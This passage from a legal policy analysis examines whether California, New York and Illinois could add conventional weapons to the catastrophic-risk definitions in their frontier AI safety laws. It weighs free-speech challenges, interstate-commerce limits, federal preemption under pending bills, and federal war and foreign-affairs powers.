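The general clause would also be harder to defend under strict scrutiny, which requires a legislature to use a less restrictive alternative if one would serve its purpose. A challenger could argue that a longer list of weapons is such an alternative. The state could answer that it needs the clause because no list covers unforeseen dangers. But it would then be defending a duty to speculate in public, and judges who objected to making businesses "opine" on harm to children would probably object to that too.

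California's climate laws offer another comparison. During an appeal, the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261, which requires companies to report their climate-related financial risks, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025). It left in force a companion law that requires emissions figures. At the January 2026 hearing, the judges explored where to draw the line between standardised data and narrative that depends on judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*. An interim order is weak evidence of how a court will finally rule, but a state adding weapons to its AI law would have to consider the same distinction.

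### Bomb manuals and gun files

Americans can lawfully own most firearms and publish much about how to make them, which is not true of nerve agents. A clause covering all conventional weapons would therefore affect more protected activity than the CBRN clause does.

Courts have sometimes allowed limits on dangerous instructions. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, though the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual the killer followed. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. An AI developer normally has no such intent, so the case offers limited support for restricting model outputs about weapons.

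Digital gun files are harder to classify because they are both information and close to being a tool. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in a case about encryption that the First Amendment protects computer source code. When the State Department ordered Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for 3D-printed guns, the company sued on free-speech grounds. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to block the order while the case continued. It based that decision on national security and did not decide whether the order violated the First Amendment. One judge dissented, reasoning that the files were speech and that the government was probably suppressing them unlawfully.

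All of these cases concerned people who had published something or wanted to. A state AI law would only require a developer to test its model and report on the risk, and the developer could still let it answer questions about rifles. A challenger would reply that the duty to reduce risk encourages companies to block lawful answers, as in the children's case. That argument would be stronger for firearms, because a hunter or a licensed gunsmith might ask the same question as a killer.

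New York would have a particular difficulty because the office that receives reports under the RAISE Act is in the state's Department of Financial Services. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the association to pursue its claim that a former head of that department had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its gun advocacy. A neutral reporting duty is very different from the threats alleged in that case, but officials who criticised a developer for answering questions about guns could expect a lawsuit citing *Vullo*.

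Second Amendment claims look weaker. The Supreme Court held in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) that the amendment protects weapons in common use but not "dangerous and unusual" ones, so it covers rifles but not CBRN weapons. It is less clear whether the right to keep a gun includes a right to make one. In autumn 2022, a federal judge in Delaware thought it did and blocked part of a ban on untraceable home-made guns, while a judge in California refused to block limits on machines for milling gun parts. Neither ruling suggests that anyone has a right to a chatbot's help, and a reporting duty does not stop anyone from keeping a gun.

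The casualty threshold and the exclusion for public information would already keep most questions about guns outside the definition. A legislature could avoid nearly all the remaining legal challenges by naming explosives, missiles and armed drones but not firearms. However, the law would then leave out attacks like the 2017 Las Vegas shooting.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts infer from this a limit on state laws, known as the *dormant Commerce Clause*, that applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. It mainly prevents a state from favouring its own businesses over those of other states. Under the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a court can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits.

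In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a California law that banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small spaces. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law that in practice controls how people farm elsewhere, and that this law's burden outweighed any benefit to Californians. They did not claim that the law discriminated against them.

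The Court ruled against them and rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid because it has large effects in other states. The justices disagreed about how to weigh the burden against the benefit, and some doubted that judges could compare a financial cost with a moral interest in animal welfare. Akerman notes that the Court called for "extreme caution" before judges strike down state laws that do not discriminate.

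After *Ross*, the frontier AI laws look fairly safe from interstate commerce challenges. California's law can hardly be meant to protect local companies from outsiders, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters there, and the New York and Illinois acts apply the same duties wherever a developer is based. Preventing mass casualties is also an easier benefit to defend than the welfare of pigs, which the law in *Ross* protected.

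A wider definition would add some burden by requiring more testing and reporting. But a developer would test each model once for the whole country, so the cost would hardly rise if a second state asked for the same results.

Inconsistent definitions would be the larger burden. The three definitions now match closely, so a company can write one framework for all of them. If Illinois named conventional weapons, New York named only autonomous ones and California restored the general clause, the company would have to satisfy three different standards. The states therefore have a good practical reason to amend their laws together, but after *Ross* the inconsistency would probably not make any of the laws unconstitutional.

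Illinois's act lets the state emergency agency accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rules if, among other conditions, the standard treats catastrophic risk similarly. Akerman thinks this option helps the state's defence on interstate commerce. If Illinois widened its definition of catastrophic risk and a future federal standard covered only CBRN weapons, the two might no longer be similar enough for the agency to accept the federal standard.

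Challengers have not relied much on this argument. X Corp. included it in its complaint against AB 587 but did not seek an injunction on that basis. According to the Ninth Circuit in 2026, the trial judge in NetChoice's second attempt to block the children's law found the association unlikely to win on this argument, partly because the briefs said so little about it.

### Lawsuits up to December 2026

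No suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 was publicly known by early December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, the Illinois bill, which removes two of the most likely plaintiffs. The most important pending case concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data.

Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued over AB 2013 in December 2025. It argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He thought the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. But he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end.

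xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had not published a decision by November 28. The law remains in force, and the proceedings before Judge Bernal are on hold.

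Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for the company could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Two campaigners on California's side told the outlet they expected the state to win. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* makes the case for the state, arguing that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

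Even if California wins, the ruling might be of limited help to the frontier AI laws. Training-data summaries give customers information about the product, whereas disclosing the results of bomb-making tests mostly protects people who never use the model. A court could therefore decide that the test results are not commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. A state could tie the tests more closely to the product by presenting the results as information about its safety. Tests for nerve agents already face the same difficulty.

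The company has also sued two other states. In April 2026 it challenged Colorado's law on AI systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it claimed that the law restricted how developers design their systems and compelled speech on contentious issues. The federal government joined the suit, and before the law took effect, Colorado repealed it and replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. Akerman points out that the law was already in political trouble, so the repeal is little evidence of whether xAI's arguments were sound.

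In July xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, which restricts what models produce rather than requiring disclosure. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that on September 4 a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, and that xAI appealed the same day. A month later gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that xAI had blocked the ban before it took effect. That is hard to reconcile with the court record, since the ban took effect on August 1. The ban's current status is uncertain.

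States have won at least one of these cases outright. A federal court in New York dismissed a First Amendment challenge to a law that makes businesses tell customers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* cites this decision and Judge Bernal's as signs of an emerging consensus that AI disclosures are commercial speech. Two trial court decisions are weak evidence of a consensus, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling on AB 2013 could end it.

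## Federal preemption in existing law and pending bills

Congress could still override a definition that survives a First Amendment challenge. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called *preemption*. Existing federal weapons laws allow a named-weapons clause, and President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws does not change that. The bills before Congress pose a greater risk. The most developed, the FRONTIER Act, would displace most of the three state laws, but its definition is so narrow that part of a state duty on conventional weapons might remain in force.

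### Express, field and conflict preemption

Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. In 1992 the Supreme Court relied on it to stop states from policing advertisements for air fares.

Even without an express preemption clause, courts infer field preemption where federal regulation is so complete that Congress must have meant to leave no room for the states. For example, only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear power plants. In 1983, the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new plants because it accepted that the state's reasons were economic.

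Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In a 2011 case, patients argued that state law required a stronger warning on generic drugs, but federal law required generic labels to match the brand-name labels. The manufacturers could not comply with both, so the federal rule prevailed.

Courts often presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over public safety. The presumption counts for less when a statute has an express preemption clause.

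### Explosives, firearms and arms exports

The federal explosives law of 1970 requires a licence or permit to import, sell or receive explosives, and sets rules for storing them. Congress said in the statute that it did not intend to "occupy the field", so the statute preempts state law only where the two are in "direct and positive conflict".

A duty to test whether a model helps people build bombs creates no such conflict. A related federal provision makes it a crime to teach bomb-making with the intent that someone use the lesson for a violent crime, but a developer that grades its model's answers lacks that intent. A developer would need federal approval to build the device and see whether the design worked, but the state laws do not require building it.

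The Gun Control Act of 1968 licenses gun dealers and bars some people, such as convicted felons, from having guns. It has the same clause preserving state law. By contrast, a 2005 statute expressly preempts some state cases by blocking most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. It would not protect an AI developer, which neither makes nor sells guns.

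Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department licenses exports of items on the US Munitions List, which includes missiles, bombs and armed drones. Its rules also control technical data, the information needed to design, build or operate those items. Giving such data to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Since 2020, the Commerce Department has controlled exports of most ordinary rifles and pistols under a separate 2018 export-control act.

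Neither export statute has a clause preserving state law, as the explosives and firearms statutes do. The 2018 act expressly preempts state law only on foreign boycotts, which is some evidence that Congress did not mean to displace every state law that touches on exports. A state that tried to license or ban arms exports would very probably lose in court, partly because of the federal government's power over foreign affairs. But a duty to test a model and publish a summary would not license or ban arms exports.

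### Technical data and redactions

The duty could still conflict with the export rules if it forced a developer to publish controlled data. For example, if a model writes working missile guidance software during a test, that software may be technical data, and posting it on a public website could break federal law. Reporting that the model completed 9 of 20 guidance tasks would almost certainly be legal. The state laws require summaries of assessments and their results, which a developer can usually write without including controlled data.

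The state laws also let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In California, a developer must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If a company can obey the export rules by redacting what it publishes, it will struggle to convince a court that it cannot obey both those rules and the state law.

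The present definition already raises this problem. The Munitions List includes chemical and biological agents, and the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design even more tightly. Developers that assess those dangers therefore have to check their documents for controlled information. Adding missiles to the definition would give them more documents to check.

Developers' confidential submissions to the state are less well protected. California's redaction clause refers to documents that a developer publishes, but developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risks privately to a state office. Sending technical data to an American agency is not normally an export, but letting a foreign national on the staff of the agency or an Illinois auditor read it could be. A legislature that added conventional weapons to its law could remove the doubt by letting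 developers withhold export-controlled data from these submissions too.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to recommend legislation preempting state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). It also required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. Those could include laws that compel companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and the administration might argue that the frontier AI laws do this.

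The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, and the federal government later joined xAI's suit against Colorado. The government is not known to have challenged any of the three frontier AI laws.

Less is clear about the Commerce Department, whose review was due in March. The order also told the department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with onerous AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that the fund still faced legal uncertainty and that Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had separately objected to the Federal Communications Commission's attempts to preempt state AI laws. The article described the administration's effort as stalled in the courts, but it mentioned no legal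 action against the order beyond a threat to sue.

An executive order cannot by itself preempt a state statute. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, while an executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. An order has legal force only if the president issues it under a power granted by Congress or the Constitution. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not make Texas courts set aside state procedural rules to comply with an international judgment.

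Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only within the powers Congress has given them. No statute clearly gives an agency power over frontier AI safety. Conditions on grants also need a basis in the statute that provides the money. SB 53 therefore stays enforceable unless a court blocks it or Congress displaces it, as would a version that listed more weapons. But a state that added weapons to the list might attract the task force's attention.

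### The House and Senate proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led work on both House texts. The first, the Great American AI Act, was a 269-page discussion draft. The second, the FRONTIER Act, developed from the draft's provisions on frontier models.

| | Great American AI Act, June 4 draft | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Senate proposal, September |
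|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | The same, from a single incident | No published definition |
| Weapons covered | Weapons of mass destruction | CBRN and cyber weapons | Nuclear and biological weapons given as examples |
| Conventional weapons named | No | No | Unknown |
| General clause | No | No | Unknown |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating AI model development | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Those on certain risks from AI models |
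| Duration of preemption | Three years | No time limit | Unknown |
| Status in early December 2026 | Superseded by the FRONTIER Act | Apparently still in committee | Apparently no agreed bill |

Broadband Breakfast paraphrased the draft's definition as covering help with a "weapon of mass destruction". Some federal criminal statutes use that term for ordinary bombs too, but the draft probably did not. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition largely matched the state laws and mentioned no difference in the weapons covered. The difference it found was that the draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so several smaller nerve-gas attacks might have counted together.

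The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" meant anything a developer did or directed before deployment. A duty to test a model for bomb-making help before release would clearly fall under that definition. A duty to report a bombing afterwards might not, because the draft left states free to regulate what happens after deployment. The sponsors evidently expected a broad effect, since a document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

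The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising it and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restores the single-incident rule and changes the states' weapons provision in two ways. It replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available", so a developer would no longer have to decide what counts as expert. It also adds cyber weapons to the list, so it would cover a model's help to a human hacker, which the state laws do not. The sponsors have therefore addressed a danger they take seriously by naming another type of weapon, but the bill would still not cover the station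 bombing.

The definition of catastrophic risk would have greater consequences in this bill than in the state laws. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed assessors to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. Naming conventional weapons in the federal definition would widen the Secretary's power to suspend models, so companies would have more reason to resist it there than in a state disclosure law.

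The federal definition would also be hard to update. Officials could raise the bill's computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but the bill gives them no similar power to add a weapon to the list.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day the sponsors introduced it, with no further action by early September. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

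Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a more demanding law, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, September 11, 2026). The proposed *duty of care* would require companies to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The negotiators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

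*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that the negotiators had published no text by September 14, so nobody outside the talks can say exactly what "catastrophic" would mean. Cruz spoke of "biological or nuclear threats", and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, added cyberattacks. None of the senators Rozen quotes mentioned explosives, missiles or drones. A duty of care would be closer to SB 1047 than to current state laws, making the choice between a list and a general clause more important.

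By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

### Whether a state weapons clause would survive the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would forbid states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits, or incident reporting. The bill's own definition of catastrophic risk, rather than a state's, would determine what falls within those areas.

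The bill ties the areas of disclosure and audits to "catastrophic risks", which it limits to CBRN and cyber weapons, certain unsupervised conduct, and loss of control. That list does not include help with a truck bomb, so California could argue that the bill would displace its duty to publish test results on nerve agents but not a duty to publish results on explosives. The sponsors' press release on the website Capitol Releases supports this reading, saying that they narrowed the preemption to "the catastrophic-risk issues the federal framework itself addresses".

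On incident reporting, the bill refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a model's use to cause "catastrophic harm", a phrase it does not define. This wording would probably preempt a state rule requiring a developer to report the station bombing, even though the state could still require the developer to publish its tests on bombs.

A comparable-severity clause could cover both help with a cyber weapon, which the federal definition includes, and help with sabotaging a dam by conventional means, which it does not. The state could enforce the clause only for dangers outside the federal definition. Developers and courts would have to compare the state and federal definitions each time, though a named-weapons clause would require less of this comparison.

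Developers would have a serious counterargument that separate state reports on bombs would obstruct the bill's aim of a uniform national standard, and that Congress left conventional weapons out on purpose. The press release announcing the bill says the standard is meant to prevent a patchwork of rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Courts often infer that Congress meant to leave in place state laws that fall outside an express preemption clause, but that inference is not conclusive.

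The word "new" is also ambiguous. If it refers to obligations that states impose after the federal act, laws already in force would survive, and a state would gain by widening its definition early. But the bill stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is meant to preempt. The summary is not law, but a court would be unlikely to read the clause as sparing the statutes listed there.

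### Equivalent federal standards

If Congress passed a law without preempting the states, developers might have to file similar reports twice. California and Illinois have provisions to prevent this.

California's provision covers only incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rules meets its California reporting duty by doing so, even if it never sends a report to California. The Illinois provision is not limited to incident reporting and lets the state emergency agency accept a federal standard that treats catastrophic risk similarly.

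In California, as in Illinois, a wider definition would make it harder to find that a federal rule is equivalent to state law. If California named conventional weapons and a federal rule required reports only on CBRN and cyber incidents, the federal rule would not cover the station bombing, so the Office of Emergency Services might have to refuse the designation. The office could still find the rules "substantially" equivalent because both would cover stolen model weights and loss of control, which will probably account for most reports. But then the new clause would not affect developers that chose the federal rule, at least after an incident.

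Losing equivalence with federal rules would add a small burden in California, where developers would have to file duplicate incident reports, and a larger one in Illinois if they needed separate frameworks and audits. A general clause covering any harm of comparable severity would threaten equivalence more than naming a specific weapon would, because a federal list of harms could not match an open-ended category.

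A legislature could avoid most of this by judging equivalence one danger at a time. Complying with the federal standard would satisfy state law on each danger it covered, and the state's rules would apply to the rest. For example, a developer could use its federal report for nerve agents and add a short state supplement on explosives.

### Keeping the definition uniform or widening it first

The federal bills are the best evidence for keeping the three state definitions identical. Their frontier-model provisions borrow heavily from the state laws, as DLA Piper notes of the June draft, and the borrowing was easier because the states had already agreed on the wording. If the definitions diverged, Congress would have no common text to copy, and companies would have a good example of the fragmentation they want Congress to end. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial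 Intelligence Act* reports that supporters of a single federal baseline already argue that consistent standards help innovation. Identical definitions are also easier to defend against complaints that state laws burden interstate commerce.

The case for widening the definition before Congress acts is that states may not get another chance. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. On this view, if a state waits, Congress will settle the question with a list that nobody examined closely. Acting now would give Congress a broader text to copy and the state's own representatives something to defend.

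This argument assumes that Congress would copy a wider definition as readily as it copied the present one, which is doubtful. At least one leading developer, Anthropic, supported the present definition when the federal drafters adopted it. If the industry opposed a wider definition, Congress might write a broader preemption clause instead. The sponsors could close the gap in the FRONTIER Act with one sentence preempting state disclosure rules on any severe harm from an AI model.

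But the past 18 months suggest that broad preemption is hard to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June 2026 draft because its preemption went too far, and endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed it. The states also have some time, because Congress is unlikely to set a definition before the three legislatures meet in January 2027. The Senate talks have stalled and the House bill is about to lapse.

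The states could get much of what both sides want by adopting the same short amendment together, but the current definition took about ten months to spread from California to the other two states. If an amendment spread at that pace, the definitions would differ for most of a year, though staggered effective dates could shorten the period in which companies had to comply with different rules. A named-weapons clause suits this approach better than a general clause because a word or two is easy to copy, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act showed when they added "cyber".

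## State authority and national defence

A developer could also argue that the Constitution makes weapons a federal matter, whether or not the pending bills pass. That argument is weak when a criminal misuses a public model. For models sold to the US military, the exclusion for lawful federal activity already addresses most of the concern. The argument is strongest for sales to foreign armed forces, which the state laws do not exclude.

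### War powers and public safety

Article I, section 8 of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for the armed forces, and Article II makes the president their commander. Article I, section 10 bars states from keeping troops or warships in peacetime without Congress's consent, and from going to war without that consent unless an enemy has invaded or is about to. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on States’ Power over Foreign Affairs* explains that section 10 also forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress to approve any agreement they make with a foreign power.

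None of these limits mentions private companies or the weapons that private people build. Section 10 also requires Congress to consent to compacts between states, but matching statutes are not normally compacts, so three states could probably amend their definitions together without that consent. In 1985 the Supreme Court doubted that Massachusetts and Connecticut had formed a compact by passing reciprocal banking laws.

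States have a general power to protect public safety that predates the Constitution. Governor Newsom relied on something like it when he claimed a role for California in the national security side of AI. Bombs fall under both this state power and the federal war powers, and Supreme Court justices disagree about how far the war powers displace state law.

The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) is the latest ruling on the subject. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, blew himself up on the base, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a badly wounded soldier, sued Fluor under South Carolina law for failing to supervise the man. Fluor and the federal government argued that the Constitution's structure blocks such suits when they arise in a combat zone.

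Six justices disagreed, holding that the war powers had never barred every lawsuit connected with a war and that no statute blocked this one. Justice Alito, writing for the other three, would have barred any state law that substantially interferes with the conduct of war. He warned that a jury might judge the military's policy of hiring Afghans.

If South Carolina's negligence law can apply to a contractor on a base in a war zone, the war powers alone are unlikely to stop California from requiring a San Francisco company to test whether its chatbot gives bomb-making advice. Even Alito's rule would probably allow that requirement. The decision helps a state less when the military has ordered the conduct, because Hencely sued over conduct the Army had not authorised.

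### Three foreign-affairs cases

The Supreme Court has struck down several state laws for intruding on foreign policy, including a California law that only required disclosure.

| | What the state did | Federal position | Why the law failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) | Oregon restricted inheritance by people in certain foreign countries | The Justice Department saw no undue interference | State judges were passing judgment on foreign governments |
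| *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) | Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma | Congress had passed its own sanctions | The state law obstructed the federal sanctions |
| *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) | California made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945 | The president had made agreements with foreign governments on Holocaust-era claims | Disclosure under threat of penalty undercut the president's approach |

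*Zschernig* goes furthest, because the Court struck down Oregon's law without needing a conflicting treaty or statute. In practice the law kept people in communist countries from inheriting, and the Heritage Foundation's *A Note on the Foreign Affairs Power* says such laws had provoked diplomatic protests. A state AI law would raise the same problem if its duties depended on the character of a foreign government, for example by treating sales to dictatorships as riskier than sales to democracies. Neither proposed clause does that. The Court has also upheld neutral state laws with large effects abroad. In 1994 it allowed California's method of taxing multinational companies, although foreign governments had objected.

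Massachusetts passed the law at issue in *Crosby* three months before Congress passed its own sanctions, according to the extract in Oxford University Press' *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2013). The federal law still overrode the state law, even though companies could have complied with both. A state AI law would risk the same result if it punished companies for dealing with a country on which Congress had set its own sanctions, but a duty to test a model does not punish companies for trading.

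*Garamendi* is the closest precedent. *California's Holocaust Victim Insurance Relief Act and American Preemption Doctrine* explains that California required insurers to file details such as the names of policyholders and beneficiaries. A developer could cite the case to show that asking only for information does not protect a state from a foreign-affairs objection.

The Court split five to four in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi*. Justice Ginsburg objected in dissent that none of the president's agreements contained anything against state disclosure laws. The majority suggested that when a state acts within its traditional field, a stronger state interest requires a clearer conflict with federal policy before it displaces state law. California's interest in insurance sold in Europe decades earlier was fairly weak. Its interest in preventing a bombing in Los Angeles is about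 as strong as a state interest can be, though its interest in a missile programme on another continent would be much weaker. No executive agreement comparable to those in *Garamendi* seems to cover private AI safety reports.

### Federal operations and contractors

A separate rule, *intergovernmental immunity*, bars states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or its contractors. The rule dates from an 1819 case about Maryland's tax on the national bank.

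In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against a Washington State law that made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford site to claim compensation for illness. The federal government once made material for nuclear weapons at Hanford, and it pays those workers' claims. The Court ruled against the law because it singled out people who worked for the United States. The justices also confirmed that a state law may indirectly raise the federal government's costs if it treats everyone alike.

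A clause naming specific weapons would be neutral in this sense if it covered every large frontier developer, but discriminatory if it covered only models "supplied to the Department of Defense". A clause naming only autonomous weapons is less clear, because armed forces are the main buyers of these weapons and a challenger could say the clause was aimed at military suppliers. The state could answer that criminals and freelance engineers also build armed drones, as Anthropic's misuse report describes. Adding conventional weapons to the clause would strengthen that answer, because civilians often misuse explosives and firearms.

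Contractors do not share the government's immunity just because they work for it. In *Hencely*, the Court relied on a wartime case in which Pennsylvania applied its milk price rules to a company supplying an army camp. The Court also kept an older defence for a contractor that does exactly what the government asked.

The best-known version of the government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, although the federal contract called for one that opened outward. The Court held that state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about. But if the government ordered an air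 conditioner and specified only its cooling capacity, the Court said, a state could still require a safety feature, because the supplier could comply with both the contract and state law.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court contrasted a hypothetical air conditioner, whose maker could meet both its federal contract and a state safety duty, with a military helicopter's escape hatch, whose maker could not. The present AI laws are closer to the air conditioner, because a developer can build what the Pentagon orders and also publish a redacted test summary. A state would be on weaker legal ground if it told developers what their military models must refuse to do. In 2022 an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not ban private immigration detention centres that worked for the federal government, because the ban would give the state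 control over a federal operation. *Hencely* gives states somewhat more room to regulate contractors, but it did not involve a state veto over something the government had chosen to do.

### State weapons crimes

States have always punished people who kill with weapons, including those who commit mass killings. After a federal court sentenced Terry Nichols to life in prison for his part in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Oklahoma prosecuted him too, and a state jury convicted him of 161 counts of murder in 2004. Congress has accepted that states share this role with the federal government by preserving most state law on explosives and guns.

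In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court protected the states' role even where a treaty was involved. A woman had spread toxic chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn. Federal prosecutors charged her under the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Court held that the statute did not cover such a local crime, because Congress had not clearly said it meant to take over work the states normally do.

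California also punishes people who make or use weapons of mass destruction. Its legislature called terrorism with such weapons "a significant public safety concern", according to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 11416*. Anyone who makes or possesses such a weapon "without lawful authority" faces up to 12 years in prison, and anyone who kills with one faces life without parole, according to the provisions on FindLaw. The words "without lawful authority" presumably exempt soldiers and licensed manufacturers, so the state can punish terrorists without claiming power over the Army.

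The definition in section 11417 is wider than the CBRN list. According to FindLaw, it includes an aircraft, vessel or certain vehicles "used as a destructive weapon". The attacker must intend to cause widespread death or serious injury through a fire, an explosion or the release of a chemical, biological or radioactive agent. The definition would therefore cover an airliner flown into a tower to set it alight, but not a lorry driven into a crowd, as in Nice, unless the driver also meant to cause a fire, an explosion or such a release.

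The vehicle part of the definition covers only vehicles on a list in the Vehicle Code. The list includes trucks with three or more axles weighing over 10,000 pounds, truck tractors and buses, but not ordinary cars, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 34500*. A car bomb might still qualify, because the list also includes any vehicle "transporting hazardous materials", according to the rest of the section on FindLaw. But that phrase comes from road-safety rules, and a court might hesitate to apply it to a bomber's car. The definition also doesn't make clear whether "aircraft" includes a small drone carrying explosives.

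Prosecutors have a simpler option for most bombs. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* reproduces a separate definition of "destructive device" that covers bombs, grenades, explosive missiles, larger rockets and their launchers, and a bottle of petrol with a wick, but not ordinary rifles and pistols.

These crimes do not widen SB 53, because SB 53 lists CBRN weapons without using the term "weapon of mass destruction" and section 11417 applies only to its own part of the Penal Code. But a court might consult section 11417 in unclear cases. For example, the section treats the deliberate release of a dangerous industrial chemical as a weapon of mass destruction, which supports counting a blown-up chlorine tank as a chemical weapon. The crimes also weaken any claim that conventional weapons are too military for California to regulate, since the state already imprisons people for making bombs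 and rockets.

### A criminal with a public model

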